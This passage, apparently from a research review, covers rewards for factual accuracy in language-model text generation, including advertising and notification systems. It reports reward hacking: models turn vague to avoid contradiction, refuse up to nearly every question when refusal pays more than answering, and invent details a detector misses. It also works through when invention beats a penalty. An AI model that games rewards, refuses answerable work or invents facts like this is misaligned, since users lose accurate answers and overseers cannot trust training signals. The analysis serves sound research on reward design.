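The larger model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Across two tests of long answers, its share of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%. Its score on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 53.9. The researchers stopped training when any general test score fell by more than 10%, which probably helped limit the damage.

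A VeriScore reward reduced false claims almost as much, to 40.6%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2. Answers became vaguer, with more statements that were too general to be wrong. For example, a biography might say that an actress "appeared in several productions" without naming one. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing verdict makes vagueness less likely because it gives no partial credit. However, a vague answer also passes a check for contradictions, so the KL penalty may have helped prevent vagueness too.

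For invented details, the larger weakness is that the reward penalises only those that contradict the sources. A notification claiming that Meilin has taught a pop star might not contradict anything in the caption of the dumpling video. A company would need to require that the caption support each claim, but this would also reject some true statements that the caption leaves out.

### When refusing pays

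Under the binary reward, "I don't know" always gets a reward of 1, while an answer with probability p of being right gets p on average. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from declining every question. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter model declined to answer 55% of the questions after training. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, and correct ones only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers made the model guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

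KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, pays 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The expected reward for answering exceeds the reward of 1 for refusing only when p, the probability of a correct answer, is above two-thirds. A model that maximised the reward would therefore refuse every question where p was lower. In four of the five KnowRL runs, the refusal rate reached about 97% to 100%. The other run combined the fine-tuning stage in KnowRL's design with a low learning rate, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. The fine-tuning had made refusals rare, so reinforcement learning had few of them to reward.

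The version that KnowRL's developers released, however, refused to answer 93.0% of 500 difficult questions, compared with 10.2% for its starting model, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that measure excludes refusals. The released version answered two of 35 attempted questions correctly, compared with nine of 449 for the starting model.

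### Rewarding the content a reader needs

A reward can discourage short, vague and irrelevant answers by specifying what a good answer should contain. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had language models write a checklist of up to 25 key points for each question, some required and others optional. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and the remaining 0.2 for optional ones, which count only once it has covered everything required. The full reward is:

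0.5 × error-free + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × win

"Error-free" is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. A language model again determines "win" by comparison. The researchers trained two models on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. The table shows results for the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Error-free answers | Key points covered | Claims per answer | Creative writing |
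|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21% | 46% | 16.0 | 21% |
| Error-free only | 41% | 33% | 11.7 | 11% |
| Coverage only | 10% | 55% | 36.0 | 38% |
| All three | 27% | 50% | 24.9 | 29% |

The combined reward improved every measure but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The other model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, showed a similar pattern. With the error-free reward alone, its answers became much shorter within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short ones.

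Rewarding coverage alone is risky, since it halved the share of error-free answers. If the checklist includes where the actress went to school, a model that doesn't know can earn the point by inventing a school. The checklist is more useful when the generator has a source that contains the answers, as it would with a product page or a caption. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a checklist of facts, along with a preference reward and a penalty for excessive length.

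### Four ways to join accuracy with engagement

The simplest way is a **weighted sum**, in which the generator earns its engagement reward minus a penalty λ whenever the detector flags the text. Suppose an invented name adds r to the engagement reward and the detector catches it with probability q. Inventing the name changes the expected reward by:

r − λq

The penalty therefore fails when r > λq, that is, when the shortcut earns more than the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the detector catches 60% of inventions, the penalty must exceed 0.83 to offset the celebrity name worth 0.5 in the earlier calculations. It must exceed 3.7 to offset a number that wins 90% of otherwise equal click tests and is therefore worth 2.2.

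A large penalty can also lead the generator to omit true details. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of true details, a penalty of 3.7 reduces the reward for each one by about 0.18 on average. The generator will then omit any that add less than this amount to the engagement reward.

For any kind of invention that the detector always misses, q is zero and no penalty is large enough.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a reward that adds the correctness of the final answer to the average factuality of the reasoning steps, with equal weights. Because the factuality term is an average, a model might raise it by adding steps that are trivially true.

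A **hard gate** such as HARPO's makes the penalty grow with the quality of the text. If an honest text earns 1 plus a writing score of E, and a flagged one earns about zero, inventing pays only when:

r > (1 + E) × q / (1 − q)

With E = 0.5 and a detector that catches 60%, the invention would have to be worth more than 2.25, compared with 0.6 for a weighted sum with λ = 1. The gate can therefore work with a weaker detector, but false alarms do more harm, because a faithful text loses its entire writing score when it is flagged. If the detector flags nearly every draft, the generator learns little about writing well. Wang and colleagues argue that gates suppress useful content, but they report no results for a gated reward to compare with the sum.

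A **constraint with an adjustable multiplier** lets the company set a limit on errors instead of guessing the right penalty. If the detector should flag at most 1% of drafts, training updates the penalty after each batch:

new λ = λ + η × (share flagged − 1%), but never below zero

The step size η controls how fast the penalty changes. With η = 10, λ rises by 0.5 when 6% of drafts are flagged and falls by 0.05 when 0.5% are flagged. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general method, and *LACONIC* (2026) applies it to answer length.

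LACONIC limits the average response length so that hard problems can still have long solutions. An average limit on errors would be less desirable because errors could concentrate where they increase the reward most, such as in notifications about celebrities. The limit would also apply only to errors that the detector can identify.

Baidu's engineers first frame the problem for their advertising system, *RELATE*, as maximising conversions while keeping quality above a minimum. To make training practical, they then replace this constraint with a quality term added to the rest of the reward, which no longer guarantees the minimum.

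**Filtering the preference pairs** happens before training. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses a language model to score how well the preferred text in each pair agrees with its source, and by default it discards pairs that score below 0.7. It doesn't check the other text in the pair.

Checking only the winning text in each pair for inventions is useful. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, one text contains an invention, and that text wins 90 times. A filter that catches 90% of inventions removes 81 of the 90 pairs where the text with the invention won, and keeps all 10 where it lost. The text with the invention now wins only 9 of the remaining 19 pairs, or 47%. If the filter also checked the losing texts, it would remove 9 of those 10 pairs too, and the text with the invention would still win 90% of the pairs left.

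Under the Bradley–Terry model, filtering the winning responses lowers an invention's reward by log(1 / (1 − q)). The table compares how valuable an invention would have to be to increase the total reward, assuming that all rewards use the same scale and that detection errors are random.

| Method | Detector catches 60% | Detector catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Hard gate, E = 0.5 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
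| Filtering the winners | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The adjustable constraint has no fixed threshold, because λ keeps rising while the detector flags too many drafts.

Filtering would work less well for CTOP, Alibaba's system for product titles, because Chen and colleagues built each preference pair from a machine-written winner and a human-written loser. A filter could remove winning titles that promise an invented free gift, but the training data would still have no pairs in which such a title loses. Filtering also can't prevent the problem FLAME found, in which training on true text leads the generator to state facts it hasn't learned.

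Existing experiments with preference pairs suggest that training for accuracy can make a model's answers much less appealing. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs that differed in precision by more than 10 percentage points but were similar in length. It was about as accurate as their main model, with a precision of 67.8%, but won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model. They chose those pairs without considering preference, so filtering pairs that people had already ranked might reduce appeal less. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt FLAME, which uses factuality pairs for factual questions and ordinary preference pairs for the rest. They confirmed its gain in accuracy, but its win rate against standard training was 37.7%, compared with the 51.2% originally reported. They had to substitute other reward models for the unreleased originals, which may explain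 part of the difference.

### Tests with real customers

None of the general methods, including HARPO, the two rewards from 2025 and the checklists, was trained or tested on live engagement data. Language models scored how appealing the answers were, and those scores may not predict whether people would tap on a notification.

RELATE was tested on real customers, with correctness as part of its reward. In a live test, it raised the share of views that led to a conversion by 9.19% over Baidu's older production model, compared with 5.25% for a fine-tuned model with rules applied afterwards. RELATE's texts also passed Baidu's compliance screening more often (94.0% compared with 82.7%). In 300 blind comparisons covering correctness and natural wording, people preferred RELATE's text in 49% and the fine-tuned model's in 9%, with the rest tied. But these tests compared whole systems, so they don't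 show how the correctness reward itself affected the results.

The best evidence so far from a live product on how much a factuality reward reduces engagement comes from Alibaba's Qwen app, where a visual check on editing suggestions removed most of the inconsistent ones and hardly reduced clicks.
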